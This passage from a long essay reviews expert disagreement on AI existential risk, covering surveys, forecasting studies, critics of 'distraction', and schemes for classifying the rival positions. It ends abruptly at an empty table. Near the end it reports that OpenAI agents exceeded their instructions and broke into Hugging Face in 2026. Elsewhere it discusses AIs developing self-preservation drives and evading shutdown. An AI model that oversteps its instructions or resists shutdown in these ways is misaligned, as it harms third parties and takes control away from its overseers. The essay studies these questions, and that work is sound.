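Baum found only hints that skeptics were playing down superintelligence to serve other interests. Some academics seemed to do so to protect their field. It had lost much of its British funding after a critical government report in 1973, and they feared another round of broken promises. Pinker's skepticism fitted his larger story of human progress. Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, had commercial reasons to present software as harmless. But Baum had no internal memos or advertising campaigns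 like those that exposed the tobacco industry, and he said most skeptics appeared to be honest. In a survey of 45 projects that aimed at general AI, only two dismissed the risks. Baum's own institute studies catastrophes, so it too has an interest in people taking them seriously.

The opposite charge is that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI, because it makes their product seem powerful and the people making it seem important. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) argued that the real purpose of the proposed rules was to "lock in the advantages enjoyed by the existing tech giants", since a large company can afford licenses and inspections that would ruin a small one. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) traces bold predictions about AI partly to opportunism and to the start-up motto "fake it till you make it".

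Galanos suggests how fear could sell AI. Marketing researchers have found that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product, because more people hear of it. Bad publicity might have helped AI in this way in 2014, when few people had knowingly used it. The effect is less plausible for a well-known chatbot.

The evidence for the commercial charge is mixed. *Spiked* relied partly on Politico's reporting about influence on the British government, and the interest in keeping out competitors is real. But the article called it "almost irrelevant" whether the experts believed what they were saying, even though their sincerity matters to an accusation of self-interest. The charge also fits some people much better than others. Hawking had no AI to sell, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was hardly an industry to profit from it. The business literature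 that Galanos collected from 2017 promoted AI with hope rather than fear. One consultancy did not need predictions of catastrophe to attract investors, and instead reported forecasts for the AI market in 2025 that ranged from $644 million to $126 billion.

In these studies, only the specialists Galanos interviewed admitted to a motive. Many said that hype could damage their research, and that they exaggerated a little themselves to win grants. They exaggerated what AI would achieve, not its dangers.

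Baum also noted that a company wanting to avoid regulation might deny that superintelligence is dangerous, or might express grave concern to look responsible, as polluters advertise their love of nature. If the same motive can explain either position, we can learn little from it about why the company chose one, and nothing about which is true.

A speaker's motives affect how much a statement counts as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that AI seriously threatens humanity, and a company then warns you that it does. If the company would have given that warning whether or not the threat was real, you have learned nothing and should stay at 5 percent, not drop to zero as people who expose a motive often seem to expect. If the company is twice as likely to give the warning when the threat is real as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. Likewise,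 a reassurance that a company would have offered in any case should leave you at 5 percent.

Arguing about what AI can do is more useful than arguing about the motives of the people who warn about it. When several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, the computer scientist Cal Newport described the result as a "tsunami of media attention". His reply, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, begins with the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create a superintelligence, rather than with an accusation of advertising. He may be wrong, and the companies could disprove his claim by building one.

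## Whether experts really divide into two groups

Journalists had been quoting Ng, LeCun and a few others as proof that real AI researchers were not worried. In May 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, responded with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. It lists ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had all taken superintelligence or its dangers seriously. But Alexander worried that his list would make people imagine a big "controversy" between believers and skeptics, which he did not think existed.

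Alexander noticed that the skeptics kept making the same two points, that nobody was close to human-level AI and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both, and he wrote that the leaders of the other side did too. The two sides' recommendations were also nearly identical. With different emphasis, both thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban anything. Even LeCun, who considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, had said that "we still need to think about it". Alexander thought the remaining dispute was about urgency. Some people expected to deal with the problem when they came to it, while others feared that AI might improve too suddenly for that.

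The two groups did agree, but only on a small commitment of a few researchers, and not everyone accepted even that. Ng, whom Alexander counted among the skeptics, had said three months earlier that working on the problem was not productive. Experts are more divided over larger commitments. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 percent of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But when asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

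The people on Alexander's list also wanted different things. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, thought ordinary humans would inevitably become less important. Both agreed with Russell that AI could become extremely powerful, but Moravec did not share Russell's wish to keep people in charge.

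### Field's survey

Ten years later Severin Field, a fellow at an AI safety program in Cambridge, England, tried to measure how experts' beliefs were related. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes the survey, which he emailed to 1,090 people. About 10 percent (111) responded. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students and 20 of his own professional contacts, and recruited most of the safety researchers through his fellowship program.

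Field based his questions on 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to extract the experts' objections, and turned the nine most common into statements. He sorted these using a classification from *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), which separates doubts about whether the problem deserves priority from technical doubts. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the table, "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns are average ratings.

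| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
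| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

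Field found that some of these answers tended to go together. People who expected AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that we could always turn AIs off, an outlook he called "AI as controllable tool". People who expected AIs to develop drives of their own were more likely to want researchers to be concerned, an outlook he called "AI as uncontrollable agent". Respondents' wishes fitted the same pattern. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

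Field concluded that AI experts hold two distinct worldviews. These worldviews closely resemble the positions of LeCun and Russell in 2019, so his survey is some evidence that ordinary researchers connect these beliefs as those two did. But most respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and few thought safety work was a waste of time. Respondents' opinions about AI welfare were largely unrelated to their other answers.

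### Correlated answers and separate groups

Two beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but most people are near the middle on both. Researchers might similarly be spread evenly from very relaxed to very worried about AI, with no gap between them. The more relaxed ones would tend both to trust the off switch and to expect AIs to be mere tools, so the two answers would still be strongly correlated.

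Field looked for links between statements, not for clusters of people. He connected two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other (0.25 squared), though some of his links were stronger. He drew his diagram from the five statements with the strongest correlations and left out the other four, so it makes opinion look more orderly than the full survey does.

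Many respondents must have held beliefs from both outlooks. Field assigns the statement that the risks are overstated to the "tool" outlook, and the statement that researchers should be concerned to the "agent" outlook. Of the respondents, 43 percent agreed with the first and 77 percent with the second. These add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 percent expected AIs to have no goals of their own and still thought researchers should be concerned. Both combinations are consistent, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention, or worry about what people will do with a powerful tool.

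The spread of the answers also rules out two extreme camps of similar size. If half of the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 2. For Field's nine statements, it is between 1.03 and 1.32. Milder camps remain possible, because an even split between "agree" and "disagree" would give a standard deviation of 1.

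His choice of statements probably made the division look sharper. He started from objections to one argument, so he asked about points on which its supporters and critics were already known to differ. The same people might have divided differently in a survey about surveillance, lost jobs and military AI. One respondent was plainly worried, though not about an uncontrollable agent, and wrote that the pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

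The safety researchers stand out in the table, but there were very few of them. Field puts them at 9.3 percent of respondents. His percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, and all nine of the safety researchers' averages are consistent with only seven people answering. Seven people, recruited mostly through one fellowship program, can't tell us much about the views of safety researchers in general.

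### Unfamiliar terms

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (He mistakenly says in his summary that only 21 percent had heard of it.) People who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. He suggested that skepticism might come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

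This comparison is based on few answers. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15 percent is about four of them. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, given their average of 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21 percent. That is still below 41 percent, but the difference is smaller.

Skepticism could also cause unfamiliarity. A researcher who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to read about instrumental convergence. Similarly, people who can explain what Mercury in retrograde means are more likely to believe in astrology, but nobody concludes that astronomers doubt it because they don't know the vocabulary. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, when researchers who had thought more about AI's effects gave a median 9 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5 percent overall.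 Thinking about AI may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, though most of them hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading about AI changed respondents' opinions. He randomly gave each respondent one of four texts, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. The texts were Russell's 2014 comment on Edge, Bill Joy's 2000 essay, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that vividly describes rapid AI progress in the near future, and, as the baseline, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. After reading, respondents were slightly more worried on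 average, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

Field took this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes in a rating typically varied by one point, the average change for each text would be uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. His baseline text was also about the dangers of AI, although it did not mention extinction. The reading experiment in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) used a better baseline, an essay on whether we live in a computer simulation.

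Field's explanations are also somewhat at odds. If people are skeptical because they do not know the arguments, a clear explanation by a leading AI researcher should change some of their minds. If their worldviews are too robust for that, teaching them the vocabulary will not help much either. Perhaps five minutes of reading is too little to change their views.

A longer presentation did have an effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone and a physicist raised objections. The median risk estimate rose from around 50 percent to around 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none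 lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits Field's idea that newcomers are open to persuasion, though people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. Before the talk, however, those who knew more about the arguments were not significantly more worried than those who knew less, so the link Field found did not appear in this audience, which had chosen to hear about extinction.

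### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The best test of whether misunderstanding explains the dispute took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

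The participants spent eight weeks on the study, a median of 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the others. They read background material, debated online, and met members of the other group in video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. At the start and end, they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years, so a permanent tyranny alone would not count.

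| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

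The groups also understood each other well enough that, at the end, each could list the other's best arguments much as that side would have put them. The skeptics knew about instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and the concerned participants knew that killing everyone would be hard and that the case for the risk was mostly theoretical. This is strong evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded. But most of these skeptics were professional-quality forecasters, not AI researchers like those Field surveyed.

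The participants' main task was to find questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated from the participants' forecasts that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The reduction is small partly because a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent. A greater chance would by itself put today's estimate above 0.1 percent.

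Despite their different headline numbers, the groups made some similar long-term forecasts. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important intellectual work. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. They differed most about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

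These disagreements reflected more general habits of thought. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large animals after humans reached their continents. Track records have not shown which habit is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from an earlier project on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

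The collaboration cannot show that experts in general fall into two groups, because the organizers chose people from opposite ends and left out everyone in between. Even so, the two groups' final estimates nearly met, with the most worried skeptic at 2 percent and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4 percent. The skeptics' highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, whereas the concerned group's median was only about 170 times the skeptics' median. Some skeptics rejected the label, including one who said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

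### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong compared people who had never debated each other. The researchers collected what guests said about AI's risks in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast and used several language models to break each argument into its premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196.

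The guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic ones and only 16 neutral ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the models classified 82 percent of the pairs as contradictory. The figure was 37 percent for conclusions about jobs and 26 percent for conclusions about AI's effects on human relationships. For example, someone who says that a chatbot can comfort a lonely person is not contradicting someone who prefers human company. But optimists and pessimists about extinction usually cannot both be right, so Eden's "illusion of a bitter dispute" does not describe them well.

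Koçak and colleagues then traced each contradiction to the premises that caused it. For existential risk, 40 percent of these premises were claims about cause and effect and 26 percent were forecasts. Disputes about current facts made up 19 percent and disputes about values 11 percent, both lower than expected given how often such premises appeared in the arguments. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

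The central question in this debate was whether AI's makers design it and can therefore control it, or whether its abilities and failures emerge in ways they cannot foresee. This is close to Field's contrast between tools and agents, and the two studies reached it by different methods. But the debate about jobs was over whether history is still a good guide, and the debate about relationships was over whether AI adds to human contact or replaces it. A guest could be an optimist in one debate and a pessimist in another. Podcast guests are also a poor sample for measuring how divided experts are, because hosts tend to invite people with definite views.

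### One scale or several

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is better evidence on whether experts form two camps, because Grace and colleagues did not select respondents for strong opinions. They asked how likely the long-run effects of human-level AI were to be extremely good, extremely bad or something in between. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Grace and colleagues concluded that a single scale from optimism to pessimism is too simple to represent such views.

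Their estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment also varied widely. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers to one version of the question ran from 0 to 70 percent. Half were 5 percent or lower, but some very high answers raised the average to 16 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore think that experts roughly agree.

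These studies support a spectrum of opinion about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, with LeCun near one end and Yampolskiy near the other. A person's position on it is related to whether they trust the off switch and how soon they want AGI, but much less to whether they want more safety research, which most researchers do, or think AIs might deserve moral concern. The people who argue in public can fairly be described as two groups, but nobody has shown that the researchers who stay out of the argument divide in the same way. Field's survey could provide a first test. If its respondents form two separate groups, adding up each person's answers to the "tool" and "agent" statements should produce totals with two peaks and few people between them.

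## Positions that the two-sided picture leaves out

LeCun and Yampolskiy fit on a scale of how much people trust the off switch, but many others who wrote about AI in the 2010s were mainly concerned with something else. They also don't fit well into the "tool" and "agent" outlooks that Field found. Some of them thought AI was already doing serious harm while others argued about the future.

### Harm from systems already in use

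In a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She was referring mainly to the sexism and racism that developers were building into software that sorts people. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom an intelligent predator was perhaps the biggest threat, "but for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here."

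That October, in *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI, and that there was no agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they were rarely recorded as having needed further care, and the program therefore rated them as low risk.

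The mistake resembles Russell's missing variable, because the treatment that had kept these patients alive was missing from the data. But the program was not especially capable and did not resist anyone. Any doctor who knew something was wrong could have overruled it.

Other examples concerned surveillance and accountability. Chicago police used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. Wealthy investors had a right to understand the financial decisions that algorithms made for them, while poor people refused a loan often never learned why.

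Crawford and Calo also cited a May 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that a program American judges used to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as white ones. The company that made the program replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. Both statements can be true, and better measurement cannot settle whether a court should want equal rates of wrongful flags or scores that mean the same for each group. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 25 of 100 in another. The program flags 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 40 percent, but only 10 of the 75 in the second, or 13 percent.

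Crawford and Calo did not think AI was under control either. They complained that even researchers who rejected the idea that superintelligence was coming supported putting relatively untested systems into important institutions. Companies tended to fix problems only after a public outcry, as Google did in 2015 when its software labeled a Black couple as gorillas. Methods for designing technology ethically usually assumed that someone would build the system. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from many fields to study a system's effects on everyone concerned, early enough to decide against building it. In Chicago, this would have meant asking residents about the police data, and asking whether the police used similar methods to predict which officers would misbehave.

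### Floridi's two churches

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi compared both sides of the argument about superintelligence to churches. Singularitarians believed that a superintelligence would probably arrive in the foreseeable future and might dominate humanity, and that the present generation had to stop it or make it benign. AItheists held that computers only manipulate symbols and can never think, so there was nothing to discuss. The H.A.L. of the title stands for "Humanity At Large", which Floridi considered a bigger problem than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

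Floridi (2016) brought the argument to a wider audience in the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, where he wrote that good philosophy is "almost always in the boring middle". He compared the future of AI to a dark room in which people panic about monsters when they could turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture.

His own middle position was that a machine, such as a dishwasher, can do a task better than people without thinking better. People had also filled the world with data and devices that suited machines, so programs could succeed without understanding anything. He thought the danger was that people would misuse these programs. He wanted AI to be used on problems such as famine, poverty and environmental disasters, with everyone sharing the benefits and society bearing the cost of lost jobs.

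Floridi did take a side on superintelligence itself, though. He called any concern about it "laughable", because nobody knew how to begin building one. He granted that humanity would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. This is a fair answer to someone who argues from bare possibility, but the comparison ignores that companies were spending money on developing AI. He also offered to eat a plate of eggplant, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known conversation contest by July 2018. None did, but in 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in the magazine *Noema* that existing systems could pass as human for the length of a phone call.

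Floridi's dishwasher comparison also helps the people he was mocking. If a machine can beat everyone at chess without understanding chess, it might also beat everyone at planning or persuasion without understanding those. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments require only a machine that chooses effective actions. To answer them, Floridi would have had to explain why planning is different from chess.

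### Three groups instead of two

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described three groups in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, based on when people expected superhuman AI to arrive and whether they thought it would be good. "Digital utopians", such as Google's co-founder Larry Page, expected it this century and welcomed it. "Techno-skeptics", such as Ng and Brooks, thought it was so far away that worrying was silly. Members of the "beneficial-AI movement", including Tegmark, thought it might well come this century and that a good outcome would take work.

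The two-sided picture groups Page with Ng because neither was alarmed, although they expected very different futures. A sudden breakthrough would have pleased Page and given Ng a reason to change his mind. Tegmark's scheme separates them, but he defined all three of his groups by their views on superhuman AI, so Crawford fits none of them.

A later essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, includes people like her. Its factions are "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who work on present harms, and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China, sometimes because they stand to profit. Only the doomsayers have a rough counterpart in Tegmark's scheme. Neither classification comes from a neutral observer, since Tegmark belonged to one of his own groups and the essay openly sides with the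 reformers.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

Most people who fear an AI catastrophe imagine one decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news riot. Governments facing crises at home cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

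To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and a continental blackout is a shock of 40. Eight separate harms each lower the limit by 8. None of them is dangerous alone, but together they reduce the limit to 36, and the blackout becomes fatal. In Kasirzadeh's account, the harms also make one another worse, so fewer might be enough.

AI could wear down the institutions that the controllable-technology position relies on until they collapse, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help guard against this.

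Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast disruption spreads, but most economies recovered, and connections also let less damaged places send help. She ends her scenario without explaining why the survivors could never rebuild. She also allows for a weaker version of her claim, about catastrophe in general, and her argument supports that version better.

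Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it directs attention to interactions that a simple story about paperclips leaves out. She proposes that regulators in different sectors share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI. These measures would be sensible even if her scenario is unlikely. But she does not say how much damage would be too much, and leaves that question to future simulations.

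### Near-term and long-term

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an existential catastrophe grows out of familiar harms such as surveillance and lost jobs. People usually call these near-term concerns, as opposed to long-term ones such as superintelligence. By the late 2010s the labels also referred to two groups of researchers, whom Seth Baum called "presentists" and "futurists" in 2018, according to *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020). Baum wanted to reconcile them, and thought it more important to distinguish researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from those who want it to benefit society. His distinction also divides researchers into two groups, but it puts presentists and futurists who care about society on the same side.

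In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also tried to bring the two communities together. One of their reasons, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), was that decisions about technology today may "heavily" constrain later ones. For example, a government that lets a few companies control AI now may find it harder to regulate them when their systems are more powerful.

Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were clear enough to be worth bridging. They found that writers used them to draw several different distinctions, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues as those society was already "grappling with", but long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's AI causes in fifty years fits neither definition. The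 *AI Now 2017 Report*, from the AI Now Institute, a research center that Crawford co-founded, had already called bias "long term and structural".

Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four questions instead, each with a range of answers. The table applies them to a biased hiring program and to a superintelligence that escapes control.

| Question | Biased hiring program | Escaped superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
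| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Far beyond today's systems |
| Impacts: how far into the future do the effects reach? | From now until, possibly, generations from now | From its arrival onward, perhaps permanently |
| Certainty: how well do we understand the problem? | Well for individual decisions, poorly for effects over decades | Poorly |
| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Small at one employer, large if most employers use the program | Human extinction at worst |

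Suppose a company trains a hiring program on past decisions that favored men. Among equally qualified applicants, the program selects 20 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women for an interview. If the company later retrains the program on the resulting hires, the program learns from its own bias, which may persist after the managers who made the original decisions have left.

The harm to rejected applicants depends on how many employers use the program, and it can become much more extreme without the program becoming any more capable. If a woman applies to 20 employers whose separate programs decide independently and each give her a 15 percent chance of an interview, she has about a 4 percent chance of getting no interviews (0.85 to the power 20). If all 20 use the same program and it always gives her the same result, that chance rises to 85 percent. For a man with a 20 percent chance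 at each employer, it rises from about 1 percent to 80 percent.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting cases like this, in which current AI has lasting effects. They acknowledged that their questions overlap, since anyone who looks for extreme harms usually has to accept more speculation. They suspected that this tension was a central cause of the original division. Answering the questions also does not settle what someone should work on. Someone who believes we owe most to the worst-off people alive today may agree with every entry in the table and still choose to study hiring.

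The labels have become less useful since 2020. When OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions and broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they caused a present harm through behavior that people used to call a long-term concern.

### Ethics against alignment

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who also wanted to reduce AI's dangers, objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the two stereotypes that came out of such disputes: "ethics" people, who care about discrimination, mistreated workers and concentrated power and see these as social problems, and "alignment"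 people, who care about extinction and see it as a technical problem.

These two camps differ from those of the 2010s. Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed about whether to be alarmed, whereas both of the newer camps are alarmed and distrust technology companies. Zuckerberg and LeCun belong to neither. Crawford had no side in the 2017 quarrel, but she fits the Ethics stereotype well.

Bristow and colleagues regard the newer division as misleading too. They find that people in both camps want stronger regulation, blame competition for careless development, and worry that today's design choices will be hard to reverse. Many people belong to neither camp, including open-source developers, security specialists and those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The labels also cause offense. Calling discrimination "near-term" can suggest that the people who study it are shortsighted, and reserving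 "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it targets.

Bristow and colleagues also describe some real differences between the Alignment and Ethics camps. The Alignment camp generally tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the Ethics camp gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Many of their other disagreements come from a factual one. Alignment researchers generally think it will eventually be possible to build agents nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This was the main question of the 2010s, and it still divides people who agree on much else. Bristow and colleagues base their account on reading rather than a survey, and they withheld some references to avoid singling out individuals, so outsiders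 cannot check all of it.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims where possible, and researchers can partly test Crawford's charge of distraction. Richards and colleagues defended the charge in detail, arguing that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. Measures against different dangers can also conflict, as they do over the open release of AI models. Richards and colleagues objected to making the risk of extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not want research on it to stop.

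*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of one version of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, such talk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer attention toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The paper asks whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

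Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, removing biased material from training data might make a model fairer without making extinction less likely.

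Their evidence counts against the claim that politicians have forgotten present harms. It cannot show how many more laws on bias California would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also tested a version of the charge that depends heavily on the motives of companies and politicians, while the argument from limited time and attention does not depend on bad motives. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction.

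*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

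If the charge is right, people who read about extinction should have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
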